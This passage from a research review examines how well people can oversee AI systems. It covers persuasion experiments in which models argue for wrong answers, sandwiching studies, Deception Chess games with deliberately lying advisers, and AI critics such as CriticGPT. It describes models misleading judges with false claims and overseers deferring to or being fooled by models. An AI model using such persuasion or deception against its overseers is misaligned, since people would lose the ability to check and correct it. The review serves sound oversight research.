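The 48% is the most striking result because these students were right, their confidence averaged about 95%, and the model had already argued for four wrong answers in a row. The model with a perfect record persuaded 38%, but that gap could easily be chance. Students who weren't told the right answers did not learn which kind of assistant they had. When the researchers did tell them, the always-wrong model persuaded only 21%.

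The third experiment also shows how much of this came from the argument, because other students received only a one-line message naming an answer as correct. Without feedback, this message from an always-wrong assistant changed 16% of answers, a third of the share that the conversation changed.

Even people who noticed that the model was unreliable often followed it. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% accepted its last answer. Doctors in Gaube's 2021 X-ray experiment rated bad advice lower, but it still made them perform worse.

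### When the truth had an advantage

If people can recognise false arguments, a model should persuade them of a false answer less often than of a true one. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its track record could not distort the comparison. The model persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood.

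That advantage depended on how confident people had been in their first answer. The researchers estimated the truth's edge at about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. Confidence protected right answers more than wrong ones. The estimated chance of being talked out of a right answer was 82% at 50% confidence and 60% at 90% confidence, while the chance of being talked out of a wrong answer and into the right one only fell from 83% to 77%.

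Stubbornness alone would have protected right and wrong answers equally. The people who were both confident and right probably knew something that helped them resist the model's argument, as the broad-protection hypothesis would predict, but most of them still changed their answers. Confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

A few errors were so obvious that the model could not argue for them well. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine. When the model had to argue for day five, it abandoned its position in 54% of conversations, compared with 4% across all questions.

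When the model defended a false answer, it made at least one other false claim in 94% of conversations, so participants nearly always had a false statement to catch. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the harder case, in which an argument misleads using only true statements, as in the paragraph about the kidney patient.

The fourth experiment compared the model with human advisors. When arguing for an assigned answer, the human advisors succeeded 65% of the time if it was true and 33% if it was false. For the model, the figures were 78% and 63%. The model's smaller gap could mean that being true helps an answer less as the persuader gets better, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

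### What self-reported expertise can show

Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate their expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who gave themselves higher ratings answered more of the original questions correctly, so the ratings reflected some real knowledge. But higher ratings did not predict resistance to the model's arguments in physics, in logic, or across the three subjects combined. In probability, people with higher ratings were persuaded more often.

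This is evidence that some familiarity with a subject offers little protection. It is much weaker evidence about specialists, because only 3% of the ratings were "advanced" and most of the participants were psychology undergraduates. The researchers had also picked questions that mislead ordinary intuition, then chose which ones each person would discuss based on how confident that person was. An expert's main advantage may be that they are unsure about fewer questions. The first two experiments removed that advantage by giving each participant a question they were unsure about.

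A liking for hard thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, did predict slightly more resistance. A difference of one standard deviation on the scale, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth, went with about four percentage points less persuasion. Participants received no reward for right answers, so people who enjoy thinking may simply have tried harder.

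### Explanations attached to wrong advice

Researchers can measure what an explanation adds by comparing responses to the same wrong verdict with and without one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,192 people in the United States in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Participants rated the truth of a news headline or trivia statement from one to five, saw an AI system's verdict and could then revise their rating. GPT-3, an early language model, had written an honest and a deceptive explanation for each statement, and the researchers kept the best ones.

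A verdict of "true" with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones did. But belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not logically support the verdict than when it did. That difference is about as large as the 0.32 points added by a deceptive explanation, although the two figures come from separate analyses.

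People without special knowledge therefore had some defence against bad reasoning. That defence would not help against a valid argument from a false premise, because only someone who knows the subject or looks it up can tell that the premise is false. For example, in one of the trivia questions the researchers treated "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are in fact orange. This mistake does not affect the results above, which come from the headlines.

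In Danry and colleagues' study, participants who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at resisting wrong verdicts given without an explanation, and they believed false headlines slightly more when the verdict came with a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the reason, but people who already find a headline plausible may also feel that they know the topic. Participants who did well on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not protected either, which seems somewhat at odds with the result for need for cognition.

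A second set of experiments, reported in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024), compared students with human-resources employees. Participants decided whether job applicants met a list of criteria, with advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Students were right 73% of the time when the advice was correct and 58% when it was wrong. The employees scored 71% and 56%, so professional experience seems to have given no protection.

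This comparison cannot show what expertise does, however, because the employees were not really experts at this task. Without advice, they scored 68%, the same as the students. They had about three years' experience on average, and half of the students had worked in human resources too. Everyone in these two experiments also had at most 45 seconds to read each two-page CV.

In three more experiments, all with students, Cecil and colleagues added explanations to the AI's advice. Two highlighted in colour the words that had influenced the system's advice most. The third showed a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant met it and red if not, so a row of green bars next to the verdict "unsuitable" would reveal the error. None of the explanations helped people catch wrong advice. They did not make wrong advice significantly more harmful either, but the bars made people more confident in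 their decisions when the advice was wrong.

Highlighting and bars are a weak test of persuasion because they show what a system attended to but don't argue for its conclusion. They can still help when the system is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians correct advice on chest X-rays, sometimes with a mark showing where the problem was. The mark raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among physicians who were not radiologists and by 3.4 points among radiologists, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. On the hardest X-ray, the mark seemed to help radiologists a good deal too.

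Radiologists can usually find what the mark shows for themselves, so it makes sense that other doctors would gain more from it. A mark in the wrong place might also mislead those doctors more, but Gaube and colleagues did not test wrong advice.

### Arguments about common sense

Nearly everyone is an expert in common sense, so it offers another way to test whether knowledge protects people. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 everyday questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one. People rated each answer's plausibility from one ("impossible") to five ("very likely"). Some saw the answer alone, and others saw it with a short argument for or against it, written by the language model GPT-4o.

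An argument in favour raised the average rating of wrong answers by nearly half a point, and an argument against lowered the average rating of right answers by more than a point. On the 50 questions about social situations, right answers fell from 4.1 to 2.7 with a model-written argument against them, while wrong answers rose from 2.3 to 2.8 with one in their favour, which put the wrong answers slightly ahead. When people saw arguments on both sides, right answers were still rated about a point higher than wrong ones on the social questions and about a point and a half higher on the others.

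So people who are able to answer a question can still be swayed by an argument about it. But plausibility is a matter of degree, and some of these changes were reasonable. A dropped glass usually breaks, but someone who hears that it might have fallen on a rubber mat has a reason to be less sure. The arguments mostly made people doubt right answers. The wrong answers stayed below three, the point on the scale labelled "plausible".

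### Experts checking an AI's analysis

The best evidence that expertise helps with less visible errors comes from a study of realistic work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a technology company use an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. The professionals had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Eight counted as experts in data science and twelve as novices, based on self-reported experience and confidence.

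The data did not record who had left, and the instructions included this fact. On its own, the agent would invent a label. For example, it might label people who work long hours as likely to leave, and then use working hours to predict who would leave. Such a model would score 90% accuracy or more without learning anything about real departures. Data scientists call this flaw label leakage.

The polished report and high accuracy could persuade a reader to accept the flawed analysis, even though nobody argued for it. A novice would take 90% accuracy as a sign that the model works, while an experienced data scientist would take such a good result on a messy problem as a reason to look for a mistake.

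The experts checked more. Four of the five people who began by exploring the data and breaking the task into parts were experts, as were all four who challenged the agent's work when they reviewed it. When asked afterwards how their model worked, the experts scored 51% and the novices 22%. But four of the six experts who built a model had label leakage in it, as did seven of the nine novices, and none of these eleven people noticed. The only two participants who noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it were experts who worked as data scientists.

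Some experts didn't use what they knew. Three of the eight had left most of the work to the agent and scored zero on the questions about their own model. One handed the task to several agents at once, ran out of time to read the result and told the researchers, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." Checking was also slow, and the participants who understood their work best had completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others.

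Ma and colleagues then gave everyone a flawed plan and a flawed report to review without AI. More than half of the participants caught most of the errors stated in the text. For instance, 70% objected to a step that removed everyone who did not use a certain tool. Almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with the evidence. All 20 participants missed that the report discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the correlation shown was −0.005, which is practically zero.

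A study with six experts who built a model can't establish how often experts catch hidden flaws, but its results don't fully fit either hypothesis. Most of the experts missed a flaw they had the training to understand, which is evidence against broad protection. Two of them saw through a convincing result, though, and nobody without their training did, which is evidence against narrow protection. Expertise seems to protect people when it is relevant to the step that is wrong and they examine that step. The senior residents in the breast-imaging experiment met both conditions.

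### Persuasive systems and knowledgeable listeners

A system that wants a judge's approval can adapt its case to the judge. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) come close to testing how this tailoring interacts with expertise. They had a chatbot argue people out of common misconceptions about money, using arguments whose sophistication either matched each participant's self-reported financial knowledge or was well above or well below it.

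Arguments matched to a person's level moved their beliefs by 54 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Arguments above that level worked about as well. Arguments below it moved beliefs roughly half as much, and people rated them less convincing and the chatbot less competent. In an earlier experiment in the same series, people with more financial knowledge changed their minds less and found the chatbot less credible.

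These results suggest that knowledgeable people discount simple arguments and that more technical ones can persuade some of them. If the same is true of false conclusions, a system could overcome part of an expert's resistance by writing like an expert. But every argument in these experiments supported a true conclusion, so the people who resisted were making a mistake. The comparison may also be uneven, because the chatbot's level had to differ from the participant's by at least three steps. Only fairly knowledgeable people could receive arguments far below their own level, and they may have been harder to persuade anyway.

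Language models are good at making a case. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models and people tried to change the views of members of the British public on policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The models still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters.

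This result compares persuaders, so it does not show whether a debate champion, or an expert on the policy in question, would have resisted the model. The nearest evidence is that the models outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. But these figures also compare persuaders, and a policy question has no correct answer for a listener to defend.

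The study does suggest another way a case can overwhelm an expert, who might be able to refute any one claim but not have time to find the false one among many. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, leaving roughly 23 seconds to check each claim. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Listeners were also poor at spotting inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

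### An experiment that could separate the hypotheses

None of these experiments varies both the judge's expertise and the strength of the case for a wrong answer. An experiment that did so could recruit laypeople, students and working specialists in one field, and test their expertise instead of asking them to rate it. For each question, the researchers would prepare a right answer, a wrong answer with a visible error and a wrong answer with a hidden one. They could measure how visible each error is by telling a separate group of specialists that the answer contains an error and timing how long they take to find it.

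Each answer would then appear alone, with a plain-language argument, or with an argument in specialist terms. Right answers would need arguments as good as those for the wrong ones, so that the researchers could also measure false alarms. Another group at each level of expertise would answer the questions unaided, as a baseline.

The most important measurement would be how often specialists catch hidden errors that come with a specialist argument. If expertise protects broadly, they should catch these errors well above the laypeople's rate, but if it protects narrowly, the two rates should be close. Specialists might also catch fewer errors when given the specialist argument than when given the answer alone, while laypeople do equally well in both cases. That would mean the specialists' training had made them easier to mislead.

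By a standard calculation, the experiment would need about 90 independent judgments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50%. Researchers should run it with and without a time limit, because experts who can find an error in an hour may miss it in five minutes. They should also ask the judges to point to the error. Otherwise a specialist who rejects an answer only because it sounds too slick would get credit for catching the mistake.

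## What have sandwiching experiments shown?

A judge who knows little about a field may still reach the right verdict with a good method, such as asking the system for quotations or making it argue both sides. To find out whether a method works, researchers need to know which verdicts were right. This is hard because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out, the tasks that need scalable oversight are by definition ones where people struggle to judge performance. Sandwiching avoids this problem by testing methods on people who know less than a model while there are still experts who know more than the model and can mark the results.

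### The design

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. The experimenter picks a task at which a model is better than people who understand what the task is but can't do it reliably, and worse than experts who can. The model has most of the knowledge it needs but does not reliably use it to give good answers.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps of a sandwiching experiment. The non-experts work with the model however they like, such as by questioning or retraining it, until they are convinced that it does the task well. They aren't allowed to get help from experts or read what experts have written. The experts then examine the result and compare it with what they could have achieved by supervising the model themselves. If the non-experts have fallen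 short, the researchers change the method and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt without anyone checking the result, because nobody will be able to check it once systems surpass the best experts.

Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with much outdated research and uninformed chat. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical book. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that stayed the same. Doctors would then check the advice, so researchers would find out whether the method had let bad advice through before anyone used it where no doctor could check.

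### The first test

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching experiment. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the researchers used questions with known answers instead of experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of practice exam questions, many on specialised subjects, and QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. The model had the whole story, but participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read it. The stories therefore created an information gap between participants and the model, while the exam questions came closer to creating a skill gap.

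Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it. The results exclude one person from each group whose unaided score was far higher than the others' (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories) and who therefore did not count as a non-expert.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
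| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than the model did alone and better than they did without it. On the exam questions, they reported learning to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence their thinking. Others asked the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, and checked for inconsistencies. On the stories, the most reliable approach was to ask for a quotation and then look it up in the text.

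But the help also made people more confident than they should have been. On the exam questions, the weighted vote reached the highest possible level of confidence 84 times and was right in only 81% of those cases. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them. The participants also learned the right answer after each question, so they could find out which of their strategies worked. An overseer of a system more capable than any expert would not have that feedback. Bowman and colleagues list this among the reasons their result does not show that chatting with a model is good enough for overseeing more capable ones.

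### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

The gain may have had little to do with skilful questioning. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data and found that longer conversations went with worse results on the exam questions, but not on the stories. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second batch of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

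Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. In a rough calculation, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 57% on these four-option questions, which is what participants scored alone. If that person copied the model instead of guessing, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, the same as its overall score, they would score 76%. Participants scored 75% with the model's help.

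The match is partly luck. People tend to know the answers to easier questions, so the model probably scored below 57% on the rest, though participants could also raise its accuracy by asking it to reason step by step. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below what the participants achieved, as one would expect if looking up quotations helped them judge the model's answers. Conversation length is also weaker evidence than it seems, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

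If the explanation is right, Bowman's method would stop working as models improve. People who answer what they know and defer on the rest add only the knowledge that the model lacks. Once the model knows everything they know, they can't outscore it. The exam questions were a favourable case, since people alone scored the same as the model did when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. It found that people and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

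### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues designed their first study so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. On their own, participants answered 55% of the two-choice questions correctly, barely better than guessing. They received Bowman's questioning tricks as advice, but still did worse than if they had always accepted the answers of the model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time.

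Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This was meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. Those who read the arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%. The difference could be due to chance, but only the group without the arguments scored significantly below the model's 75%.

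Reading both sides made people less inclined to follow the model. On average, the odds they gave its initial answer roughly tripled during the conversation, compared with a fivefold rise in the other group. They were also right more often when that answer was wrong, and not measurably less often when it was right. This is the most hopeful result in the study, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance. Their planned test, of whether the arguments made people better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, showed no effect. Promising a bonus for good questioning made no difference either.

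In 40 of the 72 cases where a participant overcame a wrong initial answer, questioning had exposed a contradiction or turned up information that pointed to the right answer. A judge who relies on catching contradictions would find none if the model were consistently mistaken or lied competently.

Good questioning can also improve an answer without helping the judge evaluate it. To work out the bonuses, Recchia and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 one participant's conversations at a time and told it to imitate the questioning on 72 new questions. It normally scored 75% on these questions, but it scored 84.9% when imitating one participant whose conversations were unusually long. The researchers think the length gave the model more chance to reconsider. Newer models do much of this on their own before they answer, so patient questioning adds less.

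### Looking things up after seeing the answer

Participants in the first study had only seven minutes of chat per question and could not check anything the model told them. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The participants first estimated the probability that each option was right. They then read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The answers were again correct 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

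Neither group outscored GPT-4 after doing their research. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. People in both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Confidence rose in the same way in a later wave of 39 participants, who could earn $15 for every right answer.

One of the questions shows how this might happen. It asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 explained that the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Anyone who looked that up would have found GPT-4 was right, and so might have trusted it more. But both sentences opened with those words, so looking them up could not help anyone choose between the two, yet GPT-4 included this check in its list of things to look up. Law and surgery experts, among others, reviewed the lists and thought only about 40% of the suggestions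 were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias. Some of it could have another cause. A wrong answer plausible enough for GPT-4 to give may also have real support online, and even an unbiased reader who found that support would become more confident in the answer. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to track the confidence of people who did the same research without knowing which answer GPT-4 had given.

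Ten other freelancers answered the questions using online research but no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. The scores of people who saw GPT-4's answers clustered around 75%, which was GPT-4's own accuracy. It looks like these people deferred to GPT-4, which helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones, though ten people are too few to be sure. The two high scores show that 20 minutes online could be enough to find most of the answers.

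Hiding the system's answer until the judge has done the research may not solve the problem, because judges can often guess what the system would say. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, meaning that it shares its developers' goals. The evaluator knows what the claim is, has seen the model do well at many other things, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true.

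In the version published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2026, Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They recommend comparing more elaborate methods with simply deferring to the AI. Bowman's participants did better than that baseline, but Recchia's did not.

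### Taking advice from liars

The models in these experiments made mistakes, but nobody had told them to mislead the participants. Two informal chess games on the forum LessWrong tested what happens when some of the advice is deliberately bad. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first. Alex, a weak player, faced a somewhat stronger chess program. Three advisers, all stronger than the program, discussed each move with him online. One was honest and two were trying to make him lose, and he did not know which was which.

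Alex won. He judged each suggestion on its merits instead of trying to work out who was lying, avoided positions that looked risky, and took it as a good sign when all three advisers agreed. He said that recognising a good move was much easier than finding one. Yet at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

Alex won partly through luck. At one point, the honest adviser recommended a bad queen move. One of the liars thought the move was excellent and talked Alex out of it by making up a claim that the queen would be trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the claim was true. The liars had also spent much of the game giving good advice to win Alex's trust, but the program collapsed before they could exploit it. Alex's caution also led him to reject good advice. Late in the game, he refused to give up a pawn for a simple winning position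 because the honest adviser's proposal looked suspicious.

The gap in skill was wider in the second game because the player was a beginner. One of the liars urged him to capture a rook, which would cost him his queen. The honest adviser protested that this was a terrible blunder, but time was short and the beginner made the capture, which lost him the game. He said afterwards that he was sure the adviser who had urged the capture was lying.

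*Deception Chess* included only two games, too few to establish how skill and deception interact. The beginner had also struggled with chess notation, which would have hurt him even with honest advisers. Still, the change between the games suggests that an overseer who can't evaluate specific moves may be easier to deceive, which is worth testing. Alex knew enough to compare the positions that different moves would lead to. The advisers couldn't usefully discuss long sequences of moves with the beginner, so they fell back on general principles, which the liars could cite just as well as the honest adviser.

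### When the model is no longer in the middle

Sandwiching in its original form only works while some experts are better than the model, which is no longer true on the best-known question sets. In 2022, Bowman's model got about 60% of the exam questions right. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that language models now score more than 90% on them, which is above the 90% that Bowman and colleagues estimated for experts.

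David Rein and colleagues built GPQA in 2023 to create a wider gap. Its graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry are meant to be "Google-proof", so that a capable person from outside the field can't answer them even with a search engine. LabIndex, a website that tracks AI tests, lists scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with unlimited use of the web. Guessing would score 25%. The 31-point gap between these two highly educated groups was well suited to sandwiching because non-experts could not close it with half an hour of searching.

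By September 2026, the top score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* was 95.45% on Diamond, the 198-question subset that model developers usually report. Vals AI, a company that tests models, no longer runs new ones on it. LabIndex reports that the best models score 24 points higher than experts on this subset, and cites an estimate that 5–10% of the questions are faulty. Some model answers marked wrong may therefore be right, and a non-expert who rejected one would get credit for catching an error the model had not made. Even if no questions were faulty, a judge would have to be extremely discerning to do better than deferring to a model this accurate.

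Harder tests only postpone the problem. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced Humanity's Last Exam because older exams had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists the exam's original version as a legacy test alongside GPQA. Researchers can still run experiments with an older model, or hide a text from the judge, but either choice makes the experiment less representative of the systems they are worried about.

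Researchers could also replace the experts with another way of finding the correct answer. For instance, non-experts might judge an AI's written proof, and researchers could later use the proof assistant Lean to check whether the theorem holds. Cotra suggested using hindsight in a similar way. If financial analysts with AI assistance train a model to predict share prices, researchers could compare it with a model trained on actual price movements over a year. This approach works only for tasks where the correct answer eventually becomes known.

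### Can today's non-experts stand in for everyone?

The case for sandwiching depends on a similarity between a layperson working with today's models and humanity working with a system that surpasses every expert. In both situations, the overseer has a capable helper but doesn't fully trust it and can't easily verify its answers.

However, other people have the knowledge that a layperson lacks. Teachers have spent years finding ways to explain it to beginners, and a model can repeat their explanations. No such explanations exist for ideas that no person has had, so a system that relied on such ideas might be much harder to follow. Bowman and colleagues also point out that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had in effect practised for the test. They expect oversight to matter most on tasks unlike anything in a model's training.

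Sandwiching experiments may also underestimate how well an oversight method would work. The people overseeing a very advanced system would presumably include leading scientists, working in teams for months. Recchia's first participants were members of the public who spent about seven minutes on each question. A method that fails with them could succeed with better judges, especially if it depends more on careful reasoning than on knowledge of a particular field.

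Cotra responds to the worry about unfamiliar ideas by arguing that the methods should not depend on the judge's level of knowledge. If researchers keep all expert knowledge out of a method, and it works in several fields and for people at several levels of ability, she sees no particular reason why it should stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. For systems well beyond the experts, she proposed giving experts and laypeople the same assistance. If the method makes up for what the judge doesn't know, the two groups should produce models that behave alike. Bowman and colleagues make the more modest claim that sandwiching gives researchers experience with many, though not all, of the problems of overseeing stronger systems, while experts can still catch the mistakes.

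Cotra's answer is reasonable for a small step past the experts, but it needs evidence from experiments that vary the gap in ability between overseer and model, which neither Bowman nor Recchia did. Researchers could vary it by giving the same method and model to school pupils, undergraduates and doctoral students. If all three groups did equally well on questions they could not have answered alone, researchers would have reason to expect the method to work for experts too. If accuracy fell as the gap widened, as it may have done between the two chess games, the method would probably fail experts once a system was far enough ahead of them.

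Even a good result across all three groups would not show what happens with a system that is trying to deceive its judges. A method's failure in a sandwiching experiment is therefore stronger evidence than its success. Recchia's participants faced a modest competence gap and a model that nobody had told to mislead them, yet the simple methods still did no better than deferring to the model. More capable judges might do better, but the system they faced would also be harder to judge.

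Sandwiching could also help with a practical question that *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* leaves open. When a system trained with the best available method does something that looks wrong to the people who trained it, have they found a fault or failed to understand a good decision? While experts can still tell the difference, researchers could record every case in which non-experts remained suspicious of an answer that the method had approved, and count how often the non-experts were right.

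## Do AI critics and assistants help people catch a model's errors?

In most of the sandwiching experiments, people had to work out for themselves what to ask the model. An AI critic does part of that work by reading an answer and listing what may be wrong with it. A person may then be able to confirm an error they could not have found on their own.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example in which someone asks ChatGPT for a program that opens files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". The program checks whether a file's location starts with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir-old". A reviewer could easily miss this because the check looks sensible. But after reading an AI critique that points out that another folder could have a similar name, a programmer can quickly see the problem.

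### Critics for summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to summarise passages and to criticise summaries. Paid reviewers then listed as many flaws as they could find in a set of summaries. Some also saw eight critiques written by the model. In summaries that a person had written to be misleading, reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The critiques made little difference to how long reviewers took.

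The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the aided reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for the unaided reviewers. But the aided reviewers made more criticisms, so these figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. All of these summaries contained a flaw, so the comparison can't show how often critiques would lead people to reject a good one. Reviewers found fault with 54% of the model's ordinary summaries when unaided and 78% when aided, and some of those faults may not have been real. A commentary on the Alignment Forum, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, called the results promising but "not yet a convincing demonstration".

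Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could sometimes detect that an answer was poor without being able to explain the flaw to a person. Such a critic helps only with the flaws it can explain. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between detecting and explaining flaws did not clearly shrink.

OpenAI later applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The same programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bug was, so they could tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

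CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than they did. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They also reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

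Critics that made more claims found more real bugs but also reported more bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they did not know which setting would be best for training a model. Their main test also used short programs with artificial bugs. A bug spread across several files might be much harder for a critic to explain and for a person to confirm.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic picked out. Some people who read the critiques may also have believed in problems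 that the critic invented.

AI reviewers have since become part of everyday programming. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes one that OpenAI built because AI systems were producing more code than people could thoroughly check. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI prioritized avoiding false alarms over catching every bug so that programmers would keep trusting the reviewer. OpenAI's programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows they paid attention, but some may have changed correct code, and the figure doesn't count bugs the reviewer missed. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz said the system checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI and named over-reliance by programmers as a new risk.

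### When help spreads the model's mistakes

Critics look for faults in an answer. Shi and colleagues tested assistants that instead propose answers or do part of the work. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. Some questions asked, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a task. Others tested factual or cultural knowledge. For each question, three people answered without help, three with one kind of assistance and three with another. The researchers used the most common answer in each group of three as that group's answer.

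One kind of assistance, called Top-N, showed people up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, with no sign of which was the model's top answer. This was meant to help people recognise when the top answer was wrong.

The other kind, iterative subtask delegation, used Google's Gemini to divide each question into smaller ones. Gemini answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest blank for people to fill in. People could also edit Gemini's answers. Gemini then either divided the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review. The aim was to focus people's effort where the model was least confident.

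Average accuracy barely changed, but people became much less likely to be right when the model was wrong. The table compares people with the model that assisted them. The approximate figures in the "model right" column follow from the other published rates.

| | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | about 76% | 36.7% |
| People with Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | about 84% | 20.6% |
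| People alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | about 78% | 36.2% |
| People with Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | about 89% | 21.8% |

People made fewer mistakes overall with Gemini's subtasks than without help. Per 100 questions, they made about seven fewer where Gemini was right but about five more where it was wrong. So if accepting one of Gemini's errors is more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting one of its right answers, people would have done better without help. In one set of tasks, people had to judge whether a robot's plan was unsafe. They recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans on their own, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

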